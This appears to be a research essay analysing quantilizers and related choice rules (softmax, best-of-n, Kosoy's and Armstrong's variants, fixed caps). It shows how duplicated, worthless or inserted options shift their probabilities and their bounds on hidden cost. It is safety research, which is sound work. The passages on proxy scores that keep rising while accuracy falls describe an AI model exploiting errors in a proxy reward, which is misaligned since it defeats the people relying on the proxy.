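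The simplest fix is to divide the original's weight among the copies. Each of the ten then gets 1/30, and the best option still fills the top third. This works for any q and for copies of any option, because exact copies have the same proxy utility. They are therefore adjacent in the ranking from best to worst, and together they occupy the same part of it as the original did.

But a base distribution that shares weight in this way violates Luce independence. The best option is as likely under D as the worst on the short list, but ten times as likely as the original entry for the worst on the long one. So Luce independence, which looked like a generous assumption about D, causes the trouble with duplicates.

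### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection to Luce's theory in 1960. Suppose a traveler takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color, which the traveler doesn't care about. If the odds between any two options stay fixed, and the two buses are equally likely, then all three options have probability 1/3. Adding the blue bus has raised the chance of going by bus from 1/2 to 2/3. It would be more sensible for the train to keep its 1/2 and for each bus to get 1/4.

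Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, use a version with three buses. The traveler picks the bus with probability 0.6 when the menu has one bus and the train. When all three buses are available, the traveler picks each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. Luce's rule can't produce these numbers, because the first menu implies weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, which would give the train a probability of only 2/11, or about 0.18, on the larger menu.

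Their answer, the attribute rule, puts the weights on attributes instead of options. The chooser first picks an attribute from those represented on the menu, in proportion to its weight, and then picks an option that has it. With a weight of 3 on "bus" and 2 on "train", extra buses compete only with one another. In full, the probability of choosing s from menu A is

p(s, A) = Σ [w(x)/w(A)] · [η(x, s)/η(x, A)],

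where the sum runs over the attributes x that s has. Here w(x) is the weight of x, w(A) is the total weight of all attributes present in A, η(x, s) measures how strongly s has x, and η(x, A) is the sum of these strengths over the menu.

Options can share some attributes and not others. In another of the paper's examples, airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first, and t only to the second. The traveler likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. Given r and s, the traveler picks r with probability 3/4, because they always pick r for the destination that only r serves and pick it half the time for the one both serve. When all three are available, the attribute rule gives r a probability of 1/2, whereas Luce's rule would require 3/5.

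Gul and colleagues also show that anyone who follows an attribute rule behaves as if they drew a utility function at random and maximized it. Choosing this way satisfies regularity, because an option that isn't the best in a set can't become the best when more options are added. A base distribution built from an attribute rule would therefore keep regularity, though it would violate Luce independence, as it must to handle duplicates.

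To apply the repair to a quantilizer, a designer would first spread base probability over kinds of action and then over versions of each kind, which requires deciding which actions are versions of the same thing. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. Whether two options are duplicates therefore depends on the chooser, so buses of different colors are not duplicates for a traveler who cares about color. The definition helps if D models someone whose choices the designer can observe, but not if the designer is making D up, because then there are no choices to check.

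If the designer splits kinds too finely, a plan in ten wordings gets ten shares. Lumping too much together can shift weight from a common action to a rare and dangerous variant. Suppose people carry out some routine plan with probability 0.2, and a harmful variant of it with probability one in a million. If the designer treats the two as copies and splits their weight evenly, the variant gets about 0.1. At q = 0.4, its cap rises from 0.0000025 to 0.25. The strengths in the attribute rule allow an uneven split, but the designer then has to know how rare the variant is.

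Sharing also fails when the versions differ in proxy utility. In the earlier example with utilities 3, 2 and 1, suppose we add a botched version of the best option that ranks last. If the two versions split a weight of 1/3 equally, the best option keeps only 1/6. The top third now contains the best option and half of the middle one, so the quantilizer picks each with probability 1/2. D satisfies regularity here because no existing option gained base probability, but the quantilizer violates it because the middle option's probability of being picked rose from 0 to 1/2.

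### Counting outcomes

With equal weights, the number of options of a given kind affects the choice even when there are no duplicates. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a theorem about this and illustrates it with Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. Any three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. With a uniform base distribution and q = 1/3, the quantilizer picks the top outcome, which is a fruit under four of the assignments and death under two. With q = 2/3, it picks the top two outcomes with equal probability, so fruit is more likely than death under two assignments and equally likely under the other four.

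The theorem covers larger sets and any q. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, where B contains n copies of A. A copy here is a part of B that could trade places with A without changing the menu. It need not resemble A, so the apple counts as a copy of death. Then for every utility function, the reassignments of its values that make the quantilizer favor B outnumber those that make it favor A by at least n to 1. Survival leads to more outcomes than death does, so most utility functions make the quantilizer favor survival. The paper interprets this as a tendency to seek power.

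n depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If we split "eats the apple" into five outcomes by Pac-Man's position, n rises from 2 to 6. This matters less for a real system, because the theorem counts all reassignments of utility values equally, and a designer doesn't pick a utility function by shuffling its values. The proof also needs a uniform base distribution. The paper only conjectures that the result extends to base distributions in which every outcome in B is at least as likely as every outcome in A.

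A bigger objection to equal weights is that they contain no information about what is safe. Most of the things a machine could do are things no person has ever tried, and each of them would get as much weight as an ordinary action.

### Short programs

A measure over programs avoids the dependence on a list. Each program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. A strategy's base probability is then proportional to the total weight of the programs that produce it, so listing the strategy ten times doesn't change its probability.

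The choice of programming language matters because a language with a short command for some strategy gives that strategy more weight. If a c-bit interpreter lets a new language run programs written in the old one, every old program has a counterpart that is only c bits longer, so switching to the new language can reduce a strategy's total weight by at most a factor of 2^c. But that factor is already 1,024 for a 10-bit interpreter.

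A more serious problem is that a quantilizer over such a measure closely resembles an optimizer with a limit on the length of its output.

Let s be the strategy that scores highest on the proxy among those an n-bit program can produce, and let q = 2^−n. The base distribution gives s a weight of at least q, so s and the strategies ranked above it fill the top q fraction. The quantilizer therefore never picks a strategy that scores lower than s on the proxy.

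In the other direction, suppose a short program can sample strategies from D. With a fixed random seed, it produces the same long list every time. About one entry in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the first few multiples of 2^n entries almost certainly include one. Specifying that entry takes about n bits for its position, plus a constant for the sampling program. An optimizer allowed that many bits can therefore match or beat the quantilizer's cutoff.

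A quantilizer that picks from the top millionth of a program measure is roughly an optimizer with 20 bits of output plus a constant number of bits. Any reason to doubt that a short output makes a powerful optimizer safe is also a reason to doubt that this quantilizer is safe. A program that writes an optimizer and runs it is fairly short, so a measure that favors short programs gives it a good deal of weight.

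The quantilizer resembles the optimizer only in proxy utility, not in hidden cost, and it still samples from the whole top fraction, while the optimizer picks one strategy. The argument is also much weaker when D comes from human behavior, since people seldom build powerful optimizers.

### What people do

Taylor and MIRI had in mind a base distribution drawn from human behavior, which has its own inconsistencies. The best known is the decoy effect, or attraction effect, in which an inferior option draws people towards a similar but better one. Suppose shoppers are equally likely to buy a good, expensive wine and a poor, cheap one. The shop then adds a third wine that costs more than the good one and is slightly worse, though still better than the cheap one. Hardly anyone buys the third wine, but a larger share of shoppers now buy the good one.

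Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the decoy effect in 1982. Five years earlier, Luce had remarked that regularity was the one condition of its kind that no data had yet violated. The decoy effect violates regularity whenever adding the decoy increases the better option's share of choices.

In real shops the effect is small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the receipts and quality from ratings on a wine app, and inferred each menu from what other customers bought at the same store on the same day. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better. When one wine of a pair beat the average of the remaining wines on the menu on both price and quality,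 shoppers' preference shifted towards it by roughly 1 per cent. The analysis includes only purchases of one wine or the other in a pair, so it measures the odds between them and shows a violation of Luce independence, but not necessarily of regularity.

A quantilizer can magnify a decoy's modest effect on human choices. Suppose people choose a and b with probability 0.5 each, but with a decoy on the menu they choose a with probability 0.55, b with 0.43 and the decoy with 0.02. Let D match these probabilities, let the proxy rank b above a and the decoy last, and let q = 0.5. Without the decoy, b fills the top half and the quantilizer always picks it. With the decoy, b's probability falls to 0.43/0.5 = 0.86 and a's rises from 0 to 0.14. If people had remained equally likely to choose a and b, a's would have risen only to 0.02. The cutoff therefore accounts for 2 percentage points of the change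 and human inconsistency for the other 12. Dividing by q turns b's loss of 7 points under D into a loss of 14, and a smaller q could magnify such a shift further.

It is hard to predict whether a given set of human data contains the attraction effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) review the long dispute about it in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. Researchers have reported the effect in monkeys, honeybees and slime molds. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin found no effect when they showed people pictures of fruit, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. They argued that it occurs only when the options are described in numbers. Yang and Lynn also failed to find it with pictures and verbal descriptions, as did Trendl, Stewart and Mullett with film titles. Other groups have since produced it with bar graphs and scatter plots. In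 their own experiment, Hasan and colleagues had people choose between apartments and found a robust effect whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. But Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, report a failure to replicate a 2015 result on rhesus macaques.

D therefore depends on how people saw their options when they made the recorded choices. If the same people chose from the same menus, their choices might violate regularity when they read a table of numbers but satisfy it when they looked at photographs.

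It also depends on the model the designer fits to the record. The attribute rule of Gul and colleagues can't reproduce violations of regularity, so fitting it would remove the decoy effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by how they rank on each attribute. A decoy raises its target's rank on one attribute and doesn't help the rival, so this rule reproduces the decoy effect. It can't reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favor a middle option when there are extremes on both sides.

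### Language models in place of people

A language model trained on human writing is a convenient stand-in for a distribution over human actions. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) asked several GPT models for choice probabilities and found four context effects: attraction, compromise, similarity (a new option takes share mainly from options like it) and repulsion (the reverse of attraction).

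In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models a choice between two assets that differed in return and risk, then added a third with a lower return and higher risk than either. The models ranked assets consistently, and all of them favored an asset that had both a higher return and lower risk. But adding the third asset shifted the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On an index where 1 means no shift, the models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. In a single comparison, an index of 0.920 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 to a factor of about 15. The models had to answer with a single token and no reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a system that deliberates first.

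These shifts violate Luce independence. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates a violation of regularity with a survey question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84 per cent when "not at all important" is among the answers, but only 75 per cent when that answer is removed, even though it had received almost no probability.

The most direct evidence about duplicates comes from *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Every kind of added label changed the odds between the right label and its strongest rival. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability typically changed those odds by a factor of about 1.2.

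They then added a paraphrase of the wrong label, which makes a small case of the bus problem. The right label had an average probability of 0.656. Luce's rule predicts that this probability would fall to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase took nearly all of its probability from the wrong label, though it got about a third of their combined probability rather than half. So Jev comes close to sharing weight among copies, even though nobody specified which labels are copies.

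Padding the list also had mixed results. In a list of 255 options, 253 off-topic extras received only 6.8 per cent of the probability, whereas equal weights would have given them more than 99 per cent. If a quantilizer with q = 0.4 used such a distribution and ranked the padding last, its effective quantile would rise only to about 0.43. However, the odds between the right label and its rival typically changed by a factor of almost 3, so most of the instability would come from D itself rather than from the shift in the cutoff.

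Scoring each option separately can remove that instability. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev an independent yes-or-no question about each label, extra options hardly affected the scores, but the top-scoring label was right 8.7 percentage points less often. Separate scoring also brings back the bus problem. They tested another model, Kev-4B, which scores options independently and then rescales. Its odds between existing options barely changed when options were added, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label took a large share from the right one. A designer who uses a language model for D therefore has to choose between odds that change with the list of options and weights that duplicates can inflate.

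The order of the list can matter as well. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that, as lists grow, language models put more of their probability on options near the top, even when the options are numbered in reverse. Moving an option down a long list could therefore lower its base probability and its cap.

### A demonstrator with a different menu

The people whose behavior D models may have had other options than the agent has. The usual remedy is to discard whatever the agent can't do and rescale the rest. Ye (2026), in *Aspiration-Weighted Influence*, analyzes a follower who imitates someone with a richer menu, such as an amateur photographer who watches professionals with better equipment. If the follower draws from the demonstrator's distribution and redraws until the result is feasible, the probability of ending with a feasible option x is

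D(x) + (1 − D(S)) D(x) + (1 − D(S))² D(x) + … = D(x)/D(S),

where D(S) is the total probability of everything feasible. Redrawing is thus the same as restricting D to the feasible set and rescaling, which brings back fixed weights and everything that follows from them about the cutoff.

The rescaled distribution needn't match what the demonstrators would do in the agent's position. For example, the travelers with three buses and a train choose each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. If the agent has only one bus and the train, rescaling gives the bus a base probability of 1/3, but the travelers would take the bus with probability 0.6 if they had that menu. If the proxy ranks the bus first and q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes the bus with probability 2/3 under the rescaled distribution and with probability 1 under the travelers' actual behavior. Rescaling matches the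 demonstrators' behavior on every menu only if their choices satisfy Luce independence.

Mixing two sources makes D sensitive even to options the agent doesn't have. Suppose a designer blends a demonstrator's record half and half with some default distribution over feasible options, and redraws whenever the result is infeasible. If everything the demonstrator does is feasible, the record has a weight of 1/2 in D. By Ye's formula, this weight falls to 1/3 if half of the demonstrator's choices are things the agent can't do, even if the relative frequencies of their feasible choices are unchanged.

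An agent that draws an infeasible option could do nothing instead of redrawing. In the five-option example, if d and e become infeasible, redrawing gives a, b and c a base probability of 1/3 each, and the 0.4-quantilizer's chance of picking a rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If their probability instead goes to a "do nothing" option that ranks last, a and b keep their base probability of 0.2 each, and the quantilizer still picks each with probability 0.5.

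An agent may also have options that no demonstrator ever had. A strict model of human behavior gives these a base probability of zero, so the quantilizer never picks them, and adding them doesn't change its choices. This is safe but wasteful, since the machine may have been built to take some of these actions. A designer can make them available by smoothing the model to give unfamiliar actions a little weight, but if there are enough of them, their combined share of D can move the cutoff.

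## How other choice rules respond to the same changes

Several other rules also start from a base distribution and favor options with high proxy utility. We apply the same two tests to each, starting with five options, a to e, that have utilities of 5 down to 1 and a base probability of 0.2 each. The dilution test adds a worst option z, with a utility of 0 and half of the new base distribution. The insertion test adds a best option y, with a utility of 6 and a fifth of the new base distribution. Each option's weight stays fixed in both tests, so D itself satisfies Luce independence. For comparison, dilution raises the 0.4-quantilizer's chance of picking c or d from 0 to 0.5, and insertion changes its odds of a to b from 1:1 to 4:1.

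### Softmax weighting

A softmax rule chooses x with probability proportional to D(x)·exp(βU(x)), where β sets how strongly utility counts. It has no cutoff. At β = 0 it samples from D, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer.

The rule comes from a common way of training language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, write that many alignment methods at their core maximize expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, KL(P‖D) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/D(x)), which is zero when P equals D and positive otherwise. With a penalty coefficient of 1/β, the objective is

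E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖D) = (1/β) [ln Z − KL(P‖P\*)],

where P\* is the softmax rule and Z = Σ D(x) exp(βU(x)). Only the last term depends on P, and it is smallest when P = P\*, so the softmax rule is the optimum.

The odds between two options are

P(x)/P(y) = [D(x)/D(y)] · exp(β(U(x) − U(y))).

With fixed weights, D(x)/D(y) does not depend on any third option, so it is the same on every menu and the rule satisfies Luce independence exactly. Because all its probabilities are positive, the rule also satisfies regularity and contraction consistency.

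Let β = ln 2, so that each extra point of utility doubles an option's odds. The rule then picks a with probability 16/31, b with 8/31, and so on down to 1/31 for e. Dilution gives z a probability of 0.07 and lowers the probability of each other option by about 7 per cent of its value. Insertion gives y a probability of 0.56, and a remains exactly twice as likely as b. If z had a much lower utility, adding it would barely change the other options' probabilities, however large its share of D.

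This consistency has two drawbacks. Like any Luce rule, softmax is vulnerable to duplicates, so listing e ten times raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.25. Softmax also has no cap on the ratio P(x)/D(x) that holds for every utility function. Suppose a new option has a base probability of one in a million and a utility of 40. With β = ln 2, softmax picks it more than 99.99 per cent of the time, whereas the 0.4-quantilizer picks it with probability 0.0000025. If all utilities lie within a range of width R, the ratio is at most exp(βR), but a designer who doesn't trust the proxy may not want to rely on its range.

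Luce independence also requires β to stay fixed. Designers sometimes fix a KL budget instead, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) does when it compares methods, and β then has to change with D. In the original example, β = ln 2 uses 0.37 units of KL. After dilution, avoiding z completely would take at least ln 2, or 0.69, which exceeds that budget. To stay within 0.37, β has to fall from 0.69 to about 0.44. The odds of a to b drop from 2:1 to about 1.56:1, and e's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.06, which breaks regularity. Contraction consistency can fail too. A budget of ln 5 is just enough to pick a every time from the original menu, but not from the diluted one, where b gets some probability.

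### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n options from D and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility. It needs only the ability to draw and score samples, not a cutoff or knowledge of the base probabilities.

This makes best-of-n convenient for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it requires no extra training and works with almost any model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call it widely used, and *FUSE* (2026) calls it a key ingredient in many methods that improve a model's answers by using more computation on each question. *FUSE* also notes that many training methods now include repeated sampling with imperfect scoring. Best-of-n also applies to whole runs of an agent, such as an attempt to fix a program. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) study how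 to score candidate runs to select the best one.

Some of developers' published results use this method. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2 per cent on a set of 500 software bugs without sampling in parallel. According to R&D World, the model scored 82 per cent when Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation at the time of use. Best-of-n is one form of such computation.

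The probabilities are easy to derive. Let F(x) be the total base probability of options ranked at or below x, and F⁻(x) the total ranked strictly below it. The rule picks x when all n draws rank at or below x but not all rank strictly below it. As Beirami and colleagues show, the probability is therefore

P(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

With n = 2 and two equally weighted options, this gives 3/4 for the better one and 1/4 for the worse. Adding an equally weighted worst option changes the probabilities to 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. The middle option's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so regularity fails. The odds between the first two change from 3:1 to 5:3, so Luce independence fails too. Contraction consistency holds, because every option with a positive base probability can be chosen from any menu that contains it.

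Dilution has this effect because worthless draws use up some of the n attempts. With n = 3 and half of D on z, an average of only 1.5 draws come from the original five options. Sometimes only one draw does, and that option is then chosen even if it is a bad one.

| Option | Best-of-3 | After dilution | After insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | – | – | 0.488 |
| a | 0.488 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| b | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.152 |
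| c | 0.152 | 0.169 | 0.078 |
| d | 0.056 | 0.127 | 0.029 |
| e | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.004 |
| z | – | 0.125 | – |

Adding worthless options to D shifts probability further down the ranking under best-of-n than under a quantilizer. If each option is individually rare, F⁻ and F are almost equal and P(x)/D(x) is close to nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹, which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. If worthless options make up a small share ε of the new distribution, x's probability varies with ε in proportion to (1 − ε)(ε + (1 − ε)F(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Differentiating at ε = 0 shows that x gains when F(x) < 1 − 1/n. So for best-of-10, adding a few worthless options lowers the chances of options in the top tenth of D and raises those of all the rest. With a 0.1-quantilizer, the same top tenth loses, but only options just below the cutoff gain.

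Inserting y, however, doesn't change the odds of a to b under the best-of-3 rule. The rule picks y unless all three draws miss it, and in that case they are equivalent to three draws from the old D. All the old probabilities therefore shrink by the same factor, 0.8³. Best-of-n passes this test, which the quantilizer fails, only because y ranks above everything else. A new option that ranked between a and b would take probability from both in different proportions, changing their odds.

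Best-of-n also caps P(x)/D(x) at n, a fact that Sriraman and Block use. By Taylor's argument, the expected hidden cost is then at most n times that of sampling from D. A 1/n-quantilizer has the same cap but does better on the proxy. If each option is rare under D, a 0.1-quantilizer's choice beats a fresh draw from D on the proxy 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for the winner of a best-of-10 draw.

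Such a cap limits the harm from a bad proxy but doesn't remove it, and it does little against a bad option with a high base probability. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, ran best-of-n on school mathematics problems. As n rose, the winning answers' proxy score kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. In a small calculated example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) put the proxy's largest error on an output that was common under the base distribution. Best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum both did worse than the base distribution as they came to favor that output.

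Softmax satisfies Luce independence and best-of-n fails even regularity, yet the two often give nearly the same probabilities. In experiments with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found that the KL divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000.

Both rules had the same KL budget in the experiments. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n uses at most ln n − (n − 1)/n units of KL, and close to that amount when n is small enough that the same response is unlikely to be drawn twice. This bound depends on n and not on D. Fixing n is therefore much like fixing a KL budget, and a softmax rule with a fixed budget also breaks regularity. The two rules agree on each menu, but at a β that changes from menu to menu.

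The formula nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹ offers a second explanation, because a softmax rule would give the same formula if x's utility were (n − 1) ln F(x) and β were 1. So best-of-n behaves like a softmax rule whose utility depends on rank within D, and diluting D changes the ranks. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) deliberately creates this dependence by training with a KL penalty on a reward equal to the response's rank under the reference model. Giving half of D to worthless options then halves the difference in reward between any two of the original options, so if a was twice as likely as b before, it is only 1.41 times as likely afterwards.

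*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a compromise that draws n options and then picks among them by softmax instead of taking the best. As n grows, the rule approaches softmax with a fixed β, so the inconsistency fades, but it can be considerable when n is small. With n = 2 and two equally common options whose softmax odds are 10 to 1, the worse option has a probability of 0.30. Adding an equally common worthless option raises this to 0.35.

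### A window below the best option

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong was concerned that a quantilizer can let in too many mediocre options. He suggested replacing the top few per cent of options with every option whose utility is within a few per cent of the best one's, then sampling from these according to D.

If the rule uses a fixed distance instead of a percentage, and keeps every option within 1 point of the best, it keeps a and b and picks each with probability 0.5, as the 0.4-quantilizer does. Dilution has no effect, however many bad options are added, because a is still the best option, a and b are still the only options within 1 point of it, and their base probabilities are still equal.

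Inserting y raises the best utility to 6, which moves the window. The rule now keeps y and a, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, and drops b, which breaks Luce independence. Regularity still holds here, but only because y's weight is greater than b's. If y had a twentieth of the new base distribution, the rule would still drop b, but y would take less probability than b had. The probability of a would then rise from 0.5 to 0.79, violating regularity.

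Suppose a committee shortlists every candidate who scores within one point of the top score, then draws lots. If one candidate has 5 points and five others have 4, the candidate with 5 has a 1 in 6 chance. Adding a candidate with 6 points removes everyone with 4 from the shortlist, which triples the chance of the candidate with 5 to 1 in 2.

The shortlist does satisfy contraction consistency, because an option within 1 point of the best on a large menu is also within 1 point of the best on any smaller menu that contains it. The shortlist is also path-independent, so by Caliari and Petri's result some way of picking from it would satisfy regularity, but picking in proportion to base probability does not.

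The larger drawback is that the window doesn't cap how far the rule can raise an option's probability above its base probability. If y had a utility of 10, it would be alone in the window, and the rule would pick it every time even if hardly anyone would do it. Another drawback, if the window is a percentage of the best utility, is that the result depends on where the utility scale starts. With utilities from 1 to 5, only a is within 5 per cent of the best, but if we add 100 to every utility, all five options are. Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking, so adding 100 doesn't affect them.

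### A price on departing from the base distribution

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, extended quantilizers to sequences of decisions. In the case of a single choice, Kosoy's version maximizes

E_P[U] − η · max P(x)/D(x),

where η is a positive number. The maximum ratio is the largest expected hidden cost that P could have if sampling from D cost 1 on average, so η is a price per unit of that worst-case cost.

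The solution is still a quantilizer. Suppose the maximum ratio is 1/q. By Taylor's second result, no rule with that ratio earns more proxy utility than the q-quantilizer, so only q remains to be chosen. Let u(t) be the utility at position t on the line from best to worst. The objective becomes

(1/q) [∫₀^q u(t) dt − η].

Setting its derivative to zero gives ∫₀^q (u(t) − u(q)) dt = η. In terms of the cutoff m = u(q), this says

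E_D[max(U − m, 0)] = η.

The cutoff is the level at which the average excess utility under D, counting options below the cutoff as zero, equals η. The same equation arises in search theory. Someone who draws options from D one at a time, loses η utility on each draw and stops at the first option above m needs 1/q draws on average. The expected utility of the option they stop at, minus their expected total loss from drawing, is exactly Kosoy's objective. Worthless options increase the average number of draws needed to find a good one, so the best cutoff is lower.

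Suppose utilities are uniform between 0 and 1. The average excess over the cutoff is then q²/2, so with η = 0.005, Kosoy's rule samples from the top 10 per cent (q = 0.1). If half the mass now becomes worthless options, the originals contribute half as much excess at any given cutoff. The equation becomes q′²/4 = 0.005, and the rule samples from the top 14 per cent of the originals. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1 would sample from the top 20 per cent. For uniform utilities, when a fraction ε of the mass is worthless, the effective quantile is q/√(1 − ε) under Kosoy's rule and q/(1 − ε) under the fixed quantilizer. When 90 per cent of D is worthless, Kosoy's rule samples from the top 32 per cent of the originals, while the fixed quantilizer samples from all of them.

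Dilution still affects this rule, but less than it affects the fixed quantilizer. In the five-option example with η = 0.4, the rule first picks a and b with probability 0.5 each. After dilution, it picks a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. The fixed quantilizer also picks d after dilution, but under this rule c's rise from 0 is enough to violate all three conditions.

Inserting an option raises the cutoff if the option's utility exceeds m + η and lowers it otherwise. In the standard test, y gets a probability of 0.56, a gets 0.44, and b gets zero. Adding a rare option with very high utility can also violate regularity, as it does for Armstrong's variant. If y has a utility of 10 and makes up a twentieth of the new base distribution, b's probability falls to zero and a's rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Letting the rule choose q makes one violation less severe but introduces this one, which an ordinary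 quantilizer avoids because adding an option above x never raises x's probability.

Sriraman and Block use a penalty that looks similar but has a different effect. To counter best-of-n's tendency to exploit errors in the proxy as n grows, they penalize only the part of P(x)/D(x) that exceeds a threshold M. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the best rule is a 1/M-quantilizer, which samples from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. One can approximate it by drawing N responses, keeping the best N/M and returning one of those at random. Since M stays fixed, dilution and insertion affect this rule as they do any other quantilizer. Sriraman and Block nevertheless expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where performance needn't keep improving with more samples.

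### Caps that stay fixed

Dilution lowers a quantilizer's caps on the good options, which shifts probability to lower-ranked options. The fixed-cap rule prevents this by setting each cap once.

Let μ be a reference measure that gives each option a weight, and set x's cap at μ(x)/q. On any menu, the rule starts with the best available option and gives each its full cap until the total reaches 1. If K(x) is the sum of the caps of all better options on the menu, then

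P(x) = min(μ(x)/q, max(0, 1 − K(x))).

Adding an option below x changes nothing in this formula, and adding one above x raises K(x), which cannot raise P(x). So the rule satisfies regularity, and therefore contraction consistency.

In the example, each of the five options has a cap of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the rule picks a and b half the time each. Dilution doesn't change these probabilities, because the rule has assigned all the probability before it reaches z. Removing c, d and e doesn't change them either, whereas it would make the quantilizer pick a every time. Insertion still changes the odds between a and b. To have a fifth of the new base distribution, y needs a weight of 0.25, so its cap is 0.625. That leaves 0.375 for a and nothing for b, so Luce independence fails.

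The fixed-cap rule amounts to a quantilizer whose fraction is inversely proportional to the menu's total weight. If menu S has total weight μ(S), the base probability of x is μ(x)/μ(S), so a cap of μ(x)/q is the cap of a quantilizer with fraction q/μ(S). In the example, dilution doubles the total weight from 1 to 2, which halves the fraction from 0.4 to 0.2 and exactly offsets the fall in the options' base probabilities.

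Taylor's guarantee still holds, by the same proof, when μ replaces D. If μ is a probability distribution over everything the agent might ever be able to do, the expected hidden cost on any menu is at most 1/q times the average cost of sampling from μ. Taylor's second proof also holds, so no rule that respects these caps scores higher on the proxy. However, the guarantee is relative to μ, not to the rescaled distribution. After dilution, the rule chooses a with probability 0.5, which is five times a's new base probability of 0.1, while a 0.4-quantilizer allows at most 2.5 times. Whether the caps should shrink in such a case is a separate question from whether the rule is consistent.

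The rule also needs a fallback, because the caps on a small menu may add up to less than 1. This could happen often. If μ gives equal weight to 1,000 options and q = 0.1, each cap is 0.01, so any menu of fewer than 100 of those options leaves some probability unassigned.

One solution is to give the remainder to a default action that is always available, such as doing nothing. Adding options can then only reduce the default's probability, so regularity still holds. The default has no cap, so the cost guarantee covers it only if its hidden cost is known to be low. Doing nothing is safe for a program that recommends films but not for one that is driving a car. The other solution is to scale up the caps on small menus until they sum to 1. Regularity still holds, because scaling raises each option's probability above its cap and adding options lowers it again. But the cost guarantee no longer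 holds on those menus, which may be the unfamiliar ones where a designer most wants it.

The fixed-cap rule ranks and fills the options in the same order as the quantilizer, and differs only in not rescaling the caps. It satisfies regularity, so rescaling causes the quantilizer to violate it.

A similar change repairs best-of-n. Suppose the number of draws comes from a Poisson distribution, with a mean of n times the menu's total weight instead of a fixed n. The number of times x turns up then has its own Poisson distribution, with a mean of nμ(x), and this doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. If A(x) is the total weight of the options better than x, the rule picks x with probability

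exp(−nA(x)) · (1 − exp(−nμ(x))).

Under this rule, adding worse options doesn't change an option's chance of being chosen, and adding better ones only lowers it. A larger menu gets more draws, so bad options no longer take draws away from good ones. This rule, too, needs a fallback for when there are no draws.

Rescaling the base probabilities does not by itself break regularity. Under softmax, for example, multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the odds unchanged. Rescaling breaks regularity when a rule compares the rescaled probabilities with a fixed number, such as q, n, η or a KL budget. Armstrong's variant fails for a different reason, because a new best option can remove options with more weight than its own, and the options that remain then share the probability.

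In the table, "fails" means that a rule set between pure imitation and pure maximizing breaks the condition on some menus with fixed weights. The last column gives the rule's highest expected hidden cost, as a multiple of the base distribution's, across all possible hidden costs.

| Rule | Contraction consistency | Regularity | Luce independence | Limit on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Fails | Fails | Fails | 1/q |
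| Softmax, fixed β | Holds | Holds | Holds | exp(βR), if utilities span a range R |
| Softmax, fixed KL budget | Fails for large budgets | Fails | Fails | None |
| Best-of-n | Holds | Fails | Fails | n |
| Armstrong's variant | Holds | Fails | Fails | None |
| Kosoy's version | Fails | Fails | Fails | 1/q, for the q it chooses |
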